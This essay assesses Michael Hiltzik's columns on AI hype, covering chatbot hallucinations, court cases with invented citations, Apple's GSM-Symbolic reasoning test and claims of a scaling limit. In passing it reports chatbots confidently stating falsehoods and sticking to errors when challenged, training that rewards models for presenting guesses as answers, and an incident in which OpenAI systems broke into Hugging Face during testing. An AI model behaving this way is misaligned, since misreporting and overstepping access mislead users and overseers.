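# Michael Hiltzik on AI hype, chatbot errors and hallucinations

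## Who Hiltzik is and what he argues about AI

Michael Hiltzik, born in 1952, is an American journalist who writes a column on business and economics for the Los Angeles Times. He joined the paper in 1981 as a financial writer and later reported for it from New York, Nairobi and Moscow. In 1999 he and his colleague Chuck Philips won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for a series on corruption in the music industry. He has long written about technology, and his 1999 book *Dealers of Lightning* is a history of Xerox PARC, the California laboratory where engineers developed much of the modern personal computer. Since 2022 he has written repeatedly about artificial intelligence, and his position has changed little. He argues that the companies selling AI promise more than their systems can do, and that chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. He is not a computer scientist and relies mostly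 on researchers he interviews or quotes, so his case is usually about as strong as theirs.

### What a chatbot does

A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers users in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM is a neural network, which the Computer History Museum describes as a set of nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one node affects another. The weights start out random, and training changes them repeatedly until the network gives the desired results on a mass of data. For an LLM, the desired result is the next piece of text. After training, the model gives every possible next word a probability, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that word added. Hiltzik (2024), in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated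 AI bubble*, describes the process in much the same way and repeats the mocking name "autocomplete on steroids."

Companies add much to this, including further training and web search, but the basic step doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Likely sentences are often true because much of the training text is true. When a likely sentence is false, the model produces it just as fluently. The result is a hallucination, which is a false statement or an invented source that the model presents as fact.

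In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that their newspaper, The Washington Post, asked six popular chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every county in the United States. For one address in Missouri, ChatGPT's guide included a US Senate race that was not on the ballot. Many of the errors came from websites with wrong information, and those websites seemed to be partly written by AI. A false answer can therefore come from a bad source as well as a bad guess, and the voter can't easily tell which.

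### The October 2022 column

Hiltzik set out most of his argument before ChatGPT existed. His October 2022 column, *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*, opens with Tesla's "AI Day" on September 30, when Elon Musk introduced a humanoid robot, Optimus. The robot walked gingerly, waved its arms and held a watering can over some plant boxes. Musk told an audience of several hundred engineers that it meant "a future where there is no poverty." Christian Hubicki, a robotics expert at Florida State University, found it "not mind-blowing." Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland called the event a dud and complained that Musk never explained what the robot was for. Hiltzik saw the event as an example of hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence for them. It had a human-shaped machine, an enormous promise and a promoter with something to sell, and it suggested that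 the machine could operate without people.

On the day of the demonstration, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, posted a checklist of 18 pitfalls in news reporting about AI, which Hiltzik relies on heavily. Some of the pitfalls involve language and pictures, such as illustrations of humanoid robots, verbs like "learning" and "seeing," and adjectives like "superhuman." Hiltzik admits that his own article ran with a picture of a humanoid robot. Another pitfall is quoting only company spokespeople, or only the researchers who built a tool, which will probably make an article too optimistic about it. Kapoor told Hiltzik that people talk of AI grading homework, though nobody talks of a telescope looking at a star. He thinks some researchers hide the human ingenuity behind their systems because a claimed breakthrough attracts investors and publicity, as the label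 "dot-com" did around 2000.

The column also cites two older cases. In 2019 CNN reported that AI might match medical specialists at diagnosing disease, but the result held for only a very narrow range of diseases. An earlier study found that software and human graders gave student essays similar marks, and national newspapers publicized the result. Les Perelman of MIT then built a program that generated gibberish essays and showed that machine grading could not tell them from cogent writing. Perelman's work is the better evidence because he ran a test that the software could have passed.

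Hiltzik has since made the most use of an idea from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. She warned against a "sleight of hand" by which something with the form of a human product passes for the product itself. Software can produce a text with the layout and phrasing of a legal document, but that does not make it legally valid. Hiltzik applied the point to code too, arguing that an AI system might copy its look without the specifications that make it work. That example is less convincing now, since METR (November 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that current models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Code is a favorable case for AI, though, because anyone can run it and see whether it works.

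Hiltzik advised readers to look at who is making the claim, to keep in mind the people who program and control the machine, and to stay skeptical. But he also wrote that nobody knows where AI is heading, and that the transformation of civilization that Musk described was at least theoretically possible.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and in July 2023 Hiltzik made the same argument about chatbots. It fits them better than it fits a robot that waters plants, because everything a chatbot produces has the form of something a knowledgeable person might write. Bender's warning therefore applies to every answer, and a reader who does not already know the facts cannot separate form from substance just by reading it.

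### Five claims

Hiltzik's columns since then contain five claims, which he tends to run together.

1. Chatbots err often, and confidently. In November 2024, in *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think*, he wrote that they give even absurd answers with "convincingly cocksure elan" and often stick to an error when a user challenges it. Invented court citations are among his examples. So is a New Zealand grocery chain's recipe bot, which in 2023 suggested a drink of bleach and ammonia, a potentially deadly mixture.
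2. They match patterns and do not think. The systems "aren't 'intelligent' in any sense of the term," Hiltzik wrote in September 2024. An Apple study of arithmetic problems became his main laboratory evidence two months later.
3. The errors will not go away with more data or more computing power, the approach that engineers call scaling. In the Apple column he quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of AI marketing, who told him that "hallucinations are inherent" and will stay until some new technology arrives. In August 2025, in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, he called OpenAI's GPT-5 a bust.
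4. In use, AI saves less work than its sellers promise. Companies may have to add workers just to check the output, he suggested in September 2024. In February 2026, in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*, he wrote that AI looks "oversold as a labor-saving technology" in medicine and in many other fields.
5. Companies and investors gain from exaggeration, and a flattering vocabulary helps them. In September 2024 Hiltzik traced most of the hype to AI firms such as OpenAI and to corporate sponsors, among them Microsoft and Google. In November he added that the word "hallucination" can make mistakes seem almost innocuous.

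These claims need separate evidence because none of them follows from the others. A pocket calculator does not think, but it gets sums right. A tool that makes mistakes can still save a lot of work if the mistakes are quick to find. Court records provide evidence about errors, laboratory tests about reasoning, and workplace studies about labor. The claim about exaggeration is more about the sellers of AI than the systems themselves, and it covers both language and money.

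### Words that suggest a mind

Hiltzik's favorite evidence for the part about words is ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist, which MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s. In a sample conversation that The Guardian (2023) reprinted in part, a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, and ELIZA repeated her sentence with the pronouns swapped: "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE." *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026) recounts that even test subjects who knew they were talking to a machine thought it displayed human emotion. Hiltzik concludes that people have an innate tendency to credit a machine with cognition as soon as it seems even modestly human.

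In the same column, Hiltzik quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute on how anthropomorphism, or describing a machine as if it had a human mind, affects news coverage. Mitchell objects to using words such as "thinking" and "understanding" for "very un-human-like computer processing." She also objects to talk of rogue agents escaping from their cages, after an incident in which OpenAI's systems broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. She blames the people who failed to engineer safe testing conditions.

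ELIZA shows that feeling understood by a program is poor evidence that it understands, and this applies equally to ChatGPT. But the two programs work differently. The scholarly article *The Limits of Computation* calls ELIZA "relatively simple," and Weizenbaum wrote its rules by hand. Nobody writes an LLM's rules by hand, and an LLM can do things that swapping pronouns could not, such as write working software. The ELIZA story is therefore a reason to judge LLMs by test results rather than impressions, but it is not a basis for predicting those results.

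Hiltzik has also drawn on *The AI Con* (2025), which Bender wrote with Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The title reflects the book's thesis about motive, that somebody profits from false beliefs about AI. Bender and Hanna would drop the flattering vocabulary altogether and call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines," a phrase that the essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* repeats. Their objection to the vocabulary has some historical support. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* treats AI as a brand that dates from the 1950s and was attached to disappointing products for most of the following decades. In the 2010s, however, the same brand covered tools that did better than people expected, so the name is a poor guide to how well a product works.

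His complaint about "hallucination" is weaker. By his own account, the word comes from researchers and developers, and it names a defect. He offers no evidence that it makes readers take errors more lightly. "Fabrication," the word he sometimes prefers, arguably makes the machine seem more human, since it suggests an intent to deceive. Words that describe machines as having minds are hard to avoid, and they seem about as useful to critics as to salespeople. Hiltzik uses them himself despite his objection, writing that bots get "dumber" and "double down" on their mistakes.

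### The argument from money

A lot of money depends on what people believe about AI. In September 2024 Hiltzik cited Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, who calculated that AI accounted for more than 40% of the new startups worth $1 billion or more in the first half of that year. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, told Hiltzik that companies were releasing health chatbots too early because of "furious competition to be the first."

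An academic study supports part of the picture. For *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, read company websites, statements by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He found four building blocks in the hype around chatbots:

- companies and commentators presented them as models of knowledge;
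- people panicked about their uncanny side;
- the contest among tech giants became a spectacle;
- and some spoke of an apocalypse or a nearly religious calling.

This is evidence about how people talked, not a test of what the systems could do. It also implies that responsibility is shared more widely than Hiltzik suggested in 2024, when he mostly blamed the firms, though he had also been hard on the press in 2022.

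Suppose the motive is real, and a company would announce "our model is reliable" 95 times out of 100 if the statement were true and 90 times out of 100 if it were false. (The numbers are only an illustration.) A reader who thought the odds were even before the announcement should now put the chance that it is true at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The announcement barely changes the estimate, and it gives the reader no reason to go down to 20% either. Because a seller's motive makes its word such weak evidence, the reader needs other evidence to settle whether the model is reliable.

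Critics of AI can have interests too. According to a note beside Hiltzik's September 2024 column, Meta trained its LLaMA model on 200,000 books, including his, without payment. That is no reason to think his columns are false. Hiltzik also emphasizes that Apple published a study critical of LLMs despite having AI features to sell. A statement against one's own interest normally deserves extra weight, but Apple was mostly reporting on the weaknesses of other companies' products, since the models he lists from the study came from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Google and the French firm Mistral.

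In an October 2026 column, Hiltzik's suspicion of AI sellers led him to wrongly list OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the "purported achievements" that AI developers were bragging about. He did so because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had in effect accused OpenAI of plagiarizing his team's work, possibly through an OpenAI tool the team had used. OpenAI denied it but acknowledged that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the team's use had helped improve its models. This dispute is about credit and doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. A computer has checked the proof, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released their own heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force on the fluid,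 according to Terence Tao's "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026). Hiltzik's error doesn't undermine the column's wider point that people stand behind everything AI does.

A sales motive also doesn't easily explain why companies would frighten people. The same column mentions a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its work could pose existential risks to humanity. Bareis considers talk of apocalypse part of the hype. That may be true, but if boasts and warnings both count as selling, knowing the motive no longer helps anyone decide which statements to distrust. Hiltzik mostly argues instead that the warnings distract from present harms, such as job losses and the environmental damage from data centers.

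### What he concedes

Hiltzik accepts that AI has some uses. In the Apple column, he grants that recommendation engines work well enough, because a bad suggestion costs a customer a few dollars at most. Marcus gave him the contrasting example of a calculator that is right 85% of the time, which nobody would use. In February 2026, Hiltzik accepted that AI has helped radiologists find anomalies that people had missed, and that it can relieve doctors of office work such as insurance claims and scheduling. Topol, the main critic of health chatbots in that column, calls himself an AI optimist. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) goes further than Hiltzik and writes that randomized clinical trials have validated AI's more accurate reading of medical images.

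That fits poorly with the general rule in Hiltzik's column that AI can take over automatable tasks but fails where the work requires ingenuity, creativity or precision, since reading a mammogram requires a good deal of precision. Marcus's comparison suits the case better because it depends on how often the tool is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and whether someone is there to catch it.

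## Court cases with invented citations

Court records are the best-documented evidence for Hiltzik's first claim, that chatbots err often and confidently. A lawyer who relies on an earlier ruling cites it by name, volume and page, so anyone with access to the law reports can look it up. If the ruling does not exist, a judge may well say so in a public decision. Hiltzik wrote columns about such cases in May 2025 and March 2026.

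### The citation in Anthropic's defense

The May 2025 column *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted, opens with Anthropic embarrassed by its own chatbot. Hiltzik wrote that a big law firm had used the chatbot to help write an expert's testimony in Anthropic's defense. The embarrassment was real, but the chatbot did less than his account suggests.

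Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics disagreed with the company about how large a sample of Claude's exchanges with users it should hand over. Anthropic's expert proposed a 25% margin of error and cited an article in a statistics journal. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Dukanovic, a lawyer for the company, stated under penalty of perjury that a colleague had found the article through Google and that she had given Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed this, along with two smaller wording errors from the same formatting job.

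The article exists and supports the expert's point, although the publishers told the court that it did not exist. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) the day after Hiltzik's column appeared. She called the mistake "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but considered it less grave than it had first seemed, because a person had found a real article. She still struck the paragraph that relied on the article and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the expert's whole declaration. That was a factor in her decision to set the margin at about 11.3%.

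Claude failed at a clerical task even though the request included the correct link. Lawyers who had clicked on that link and read the article did not notice the error. Claude did not supply the expert's opinion or the evidence for it.

### The dog and the two precedents

Hiltzik's March 2026 column, *How a custody fight over an old dog*, is about Kyra, a 16-year-old Labrador retriever. According to its full headline, her case showed why lawyers "should never trust AI to tell the truth." Readers can follow the two false precedents step by step in the appeals court's opinion, which is among the course materials in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*

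1. In 2024, two years after a San Diego court dissolved their domestic partnership, Joan Torres Campos asked Leslie Munoz for shared custody of Kyra. Munoz's cousin Roxanne Chung Bonar, who represented her for free, refused in a letter that cited *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) and *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995). There is no *Twigg* ruling, and the page reference leads to a criminal case. There is a *Teegarden* ruling, but it dates from 1986 and concerns spousal support.
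2. Munoz cited *Twigg* in her declaration to the family court. Torres Campos's lawyer filed a reply that disputed her statements but did not point out that the case was fictional.
3. After a hearing, a court commissioner denied the request and told Torres Campos's lawyer to write up the order. Courts often ask this of a party, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy notes in *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The draft cited both false cases, and the commissioner approved it.
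4. Torres Campos appealed, and his side eventually told the appeals court that the two cases were "invented case law." Bonar insisted that both were valid. She added two more page references and a decision date for *Twigg*, all of them false.
5. The court told Bonar to produce a copy of *Twigg*, and she admitted that it did not exist.

In March 2026 the appeals court fined Bonar $5,000. California appeals judges had recently imposed fines of $1,500 and $1,750 for similar conduct, but Bonar had persisted after a warning and never fully explained where her details came from. The judges left the custody order in place. They agreed that the family court was wrong to rely on fictional cases, but Torres Campos had lost the right to object because his own lawyer drafted the order.

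AI's role in the two citations is uncertain. *Twigg* came from a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer, which a friend had sent to Munoz, and nobody established where the blogger got it. Justice Martin Buchanan described *Teegarden* as "apparently generated by AI." Bonar conceded only that the extra details "may have" come from AI tools. Hiltzik reports the Reddit article and the concession, but near the top of the column he tells readers that both citations were AI fabrications. The case supports a broader warning than the one in his headline, that lawyers should never cite a ruling they have not read. Buchanan treated citing an unread case from Reddit as the same offense as citing one from an AI prompt.

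Other rulings fit the headline better. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the State Bar of California includes in the same materials, a lawyer's AI tools fabricated 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had invented, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court challenged them, they submitted supposed copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also invented.

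### The Oregon winery suit

The March column also covers a lawsuit among siblings over a family winery in Oregon. The plaintiffs' side filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Hiltzik reports that Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay more than $90,000 in legal fees, on top of an earlier fine of $15,500, and dismissed the suit for good. The dismissal came in the same order as the fine, dated December 12, 2025, which NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes. Hiltzik puts the sum at stake at $29 million, but ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* puts it at $12 million.

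Clarke charged $500 for each false case and $1,000 for each false quotation, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, by the legal-data company Vaquill. He added the fees because a lawyer who knew those amounts might decide they were worth paying. The lawyers' conduct afterward also mattered a great deal. Clarke found that the lead lawyer had tried to cover up the false material by deleting it and refiling the argument. NWSidebar notes that another Oregon firm, which had filed two AI-generated citations, admitted it promptly and satisfied the court. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told Hiltzik that judges generally go easier on lawyers who own up.

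Nobody has publicly identified the AI tool in the Oregon case. Clarke thought the client had probably used it herself, and the lead lawyer has since told the court that he never used AI, Vaquill reports. The plaintiffs appealed in July 2026. The penalties are good evidence of the consequences false citations can have, but not of which product failed or whether a newer version would have done better.

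### What the count can show

Hiltzik reports 1,174 cases in Charlotin's database, about 750 of them from US courts. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The people responsible include lawyers and self-represented litigants. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

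A list like this shows that the errors occur in many courts, what form they take, and what consequences they have. It cannot give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings that a chatbot helped to write and that contain no false citations. If there were a million such filings, 2,334 bad ones would be about 1 in 430, and if there were 100 million, about 1 in 43,000. The total also depends on how many people use chatbots and how hard judges look for false citations.

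In science, hallucinated citations can be compared with a known total. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. The 111 million references cover more than one year, so the share for 2025 must be higher than 1 in 760. That is a share of all references, and most of them probably had nothing to do with a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots invent citations.

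Hiltzik considers 1,174 "almost certainly a conservative count," and Volokh told him that thousands of cases may be going unnoticed. Volokh called this a guess, but it is reasonable. In the Kyra case, the opposing lawyer and the commissioner both missed the false precedents, which would probably never have entered anyone's database without an appeal. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, is more reassuring in *Why AI hallucinations prove the legal system works* (2025). He lists several notorious examples and observes that every fabrication was eventually caught, but his list could not have included any that nobody caught.

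Charlotin is calmer than Hiltzik. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and he mostly credits better AI models and tools. The number of new cases, which Hiltzik described in March as still growing, had therefore probably peaked, although the latest figures may rise. The numbers also imply about 940 cases from before 2026. In late December 2025 the database held only 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older cases since then. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. A federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026)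 reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

### Why models invent sources

Kalai and colleagues (September 2025), most of them at OpenAI, explain in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" that hallucination results from two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It learns regular patterns well, such as spelling or the layout of a legal citation, but some facts follow no pattern, and their example is birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. Case citations are similar, since a ruling's volume and page can't be worked out from its name.

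The second stage is supposed to make the model more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to stop hallucination because most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64. It ranks higher, although it has made 36 false statements. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward them for presenting guesses as answers.

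The proposed remedy is to change the scoring. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and it would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 75% sure would then average 0.75 − (0.25 × 3) = 0 points by answering, the same as for "I don't know," so guessing improves its expected score only above the threshold. In the example, the cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser drops to 64 − 108, or −44.

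Hiltzik repeats Gary Marcus's claim that hallucinations are inherent. Kalai and colleagues expect errors from a model that has only been through the first stage of training, but they deny that errors are inevitable in a finished system. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, which disproves the claim in its strictest form. This doesn't help a lawyer much, because such a program would be nearly useless, and the argument doesn't show how often a useful chatbot would have to decline to answer. The claim holds up better for a model that answers everything from memory, but a lawyer doesn't have to use a model that way.

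### How well the remedies work

The AI industry's main remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of real documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* that Anthropic connected Claude to legal databases such as Westlaw in May 2026, which the company says limits Claude to live, verified sources. Weeks earlier, the prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had apologized to a judge for a hallucination in a bankruptcy filing. Retrieval has begun to make answers more accurate, but not 100% accurate, Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. It should work best at preventing citations of cases that do not exist. A model can still misdescribe a ruling it has retrieved, much as Claude gave the wrong title for an article whose link it had been given.

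Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-4o did much better than its predecessors, but the later GPT-5.1 got worse again and hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one false one, if the errors were independent. This result is hard to reconcile with Charlotin's view that better models explain the decline in cases. The discrepancy may arise because many lawyers use paid tools with access to legal databases. OpenAI has also released newer models since the test.

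The same researchers had better results with automatic checking. They planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using legal databases and web search. It caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without those tools, but the rate varied widely by type of error.

| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
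| The reference leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| A real case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number within the case is wrong | 18.2% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the last figure to free databases, which often leave out the official page numbers. The table does not cover false alarms, which would take up a busy court's time. Even so, the result for nonexistent cases is encouraging. A court that ran such a check on every filing could probably have stopped *Twigg* on the first day.

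Judges tend to hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. The *Noland* court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified." This is a reasonable way to assign blame, and following the rule would have prevented nearly every case described here. Hiltzik objects that AI has added to lawyers' work, because they must now check for fabrications in their own filings and their opponents', though he doesn't measure how much work this adds. Lawyers were always supposed to read the cases they cited, but Volokh told him that citing a nonexistent case was "basically unheard of" until a few years ago, so some of the burden is new.

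Telling people to check a chatbot's answers has only a modest effect. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its math. In another experiment, at the Wharton School, cash rewards and immediate feedback reduced people's reliance on faulty AI answers but did not eliminate it. An Alabama lawyer promised a court that he would stop citing made-up cases, then cited another in the next sentence.

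The rule is hardest on people without a lawyer. They may not know that chatbots invent cases, and many rulings are available only through paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis. Liu and colleagues therefore want American courts to warn these litigants and to make official versions of rulings free. A free database already covers most Canadian court opinions, so a Canadian judge can fairly expect anyone to check whether a case exists.

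## Tests of reasoning and predictions of a limit

In November 2024, Hiltzik cited a laboratory test to support his claim that chatbots match patterns and do not think. The test concerned reasoning, whereas a chatbot that invents a court case has failed at recalling facts. His Los Angeles Times column, under a headline about bots that "can't think, and possibly never will," began with an arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, but five of those are slightly undersized. How many kiwis does he have? The undersized kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

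Hiltzik wrote that more than 20 leading models "consistently got it wrong." He added that the result agreed with earlier work by Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues, who had given GPT models analogy puzzles and found a large gap between the models and people in basic abstract reasoning.

### What the Apple team tested

The kiwi problem comes from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, nearly all of them at Apple. They started from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. Because the benchmark is so well known, they worried that some of its questions had slipped into the models' training text. They changed the questions in three ways:

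1. They turned 100 questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that understands a problem should do about equally well on every version.
2. They made the questions harder by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a discount on phone bills above $10.
3. They added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing, such as the size of five kiwis.

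They tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 94.9 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.2 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 76.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 83.7 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

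New names and numbers made little difference to these models, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under a different statistical test, which some critics prefer. The irrelevant clause lowered every model's score. Phi-3-mini lost the most, almost 66 percentage points, while OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5. Only two versions of Google's Gemma 2B lost less than o1-preview, and they had answered 12% of the original questions correctly.

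"Consistently got it wrong" is a fair description of 21 of the 25 models, which all scored 30% or less on the questions with an irrelevant clause. It is wrong about the four OpenAI models, which scored between 54% and 77%. The Apple team printed two models' wrong answers to the kiwi problem but didn't report how the other models did on it. BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* describes its reporter's own test of the problem on o1-preview, which got it right.

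### Three different conclusions

These scores are good evidence that the tested models failed, but they do not show that LLMs must fail or that machines do not think. In one problem, a shopper buys $291 worth of school supplies, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Even o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, although the question was what the shopper should pay now. Seeing eight worked solutions to the same question beforehand did not help several of the models.

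The evidence that LLMs must fail is much weaker. The Apple team gave one small model, Phi-3.5, extra training on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It became slightly better at such problems and worse at problems with two added clauses, and the team inferred that more training data would not improve reasoning. Mehrdad Farajtabar, a member of the team, also wrote on X that he did not expect more data, bigger models or more computing power to solve the problem. But an experiment on one small model is weak evidence for a forecast about all future models, and the team's main results are evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini scored 54% with the irrelevant clause, the larger GPT-4o scored 63%, and o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored 77%.

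Whether machines think depends partly on what the word means. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process of using logical steps to reach a new goal, but they score only final answers. They "hypothesize" that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Farajtabar was willing to call this a weak type of reasoning, though not a genuine one by other definitions. Hiltzik quotes him on this, but the headline leaves out the qualification. A child who answers 185 has made a mistake, but no teacher would conclude that the child cannot think. The column also repeats the researchers' view that schoolchildren are much better at ignoring irrelevant details, but the team didn't test any children.

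### A rerun with cleaner questions

In March 2026 another group repeated the experiment (*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, 2026). Apple had never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the group had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. At first they found almost the same drop as the Apple team. Then they had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose added clause a sensible reader might use in the calculation, such as a note that three of a basketball player's three-point shots had turned out to be two-pointers. That left 117 of the 945 questions. On those, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by at most two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

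Progress since 2024 cannot explain this, because the group used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple team published. The group concludes that it was reasonable for the models to treat the extra fact as relevant, since people don't usually mention facts that don't matter. That explains the basketball question well but the kiwi question less well, because on any ordinary reading a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi.

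Another problem is that the filter was itself an LLM. If LLMs tend to misread the same clauses, GPT-5.5 would tend to reject those clauses as ambiguous, and the drop would vanish even if the weakness were real. Claude Opus, used as a second filter, kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the remaining drop was still not significant. That is somewhat reassuring, though the two filters often disagreed. The rerun casts real doubt on the size of the effect Apple reported, at least for the better models, but settling the matter would take Apple's original questions and human judges.

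### GPT-5 and the wall

Hiltzik's next evidence for a limit was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised something like a "PhD-level expert" in any subject. Users soon posted a map of the United States with misspelled state names and presidential portraits with names such as "Gearge Washington," and Hiltzik used both in his column that month. OpenAI's developer documentation lists text as GPT-5's only output, so ChatGPT almost certainly used a separate image generator to make these pictures. The misspellings therefore reveal little about GPT-5's knowledge. They are better evidence that the product fell short of Altman's promise, because a customer who expected an expert still got a useless map.

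He also wrote that GPT-5 was no better at math than its predecessors. OpenAI's own scores at release contradict this. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high school math contest, GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools, while o3, released in April of that year, had scored 88.9%. This was an improvement, but a smaller one than Altman's language suggested. ChatGPT also switched automatically between a quick version of GPT-5 and a slower one that reasoned better, so some of the disappointed users had probably used the quick one.

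Apart from its claims about productivity and profit, the column's main conclusion was that scaling had hit a wall. GPT-5 was weak evidence for that. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 in models such as o1 and o3, so the gain from the last release looked small. Stronger evidence of a limit would be gains that shrank over several releases in a row.

### Brooks's dated predictions

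In January 2026, Hiltzik made a broader case for patience in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*. The roboticist is Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratories and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain date, no earlier than a certain date, or not in his lifetime. In his eighth scorecard, he found that the predictions had held up well, but that he had been a little too optimistic. For example, he had expected no robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028, and he now sees no general solution coming.

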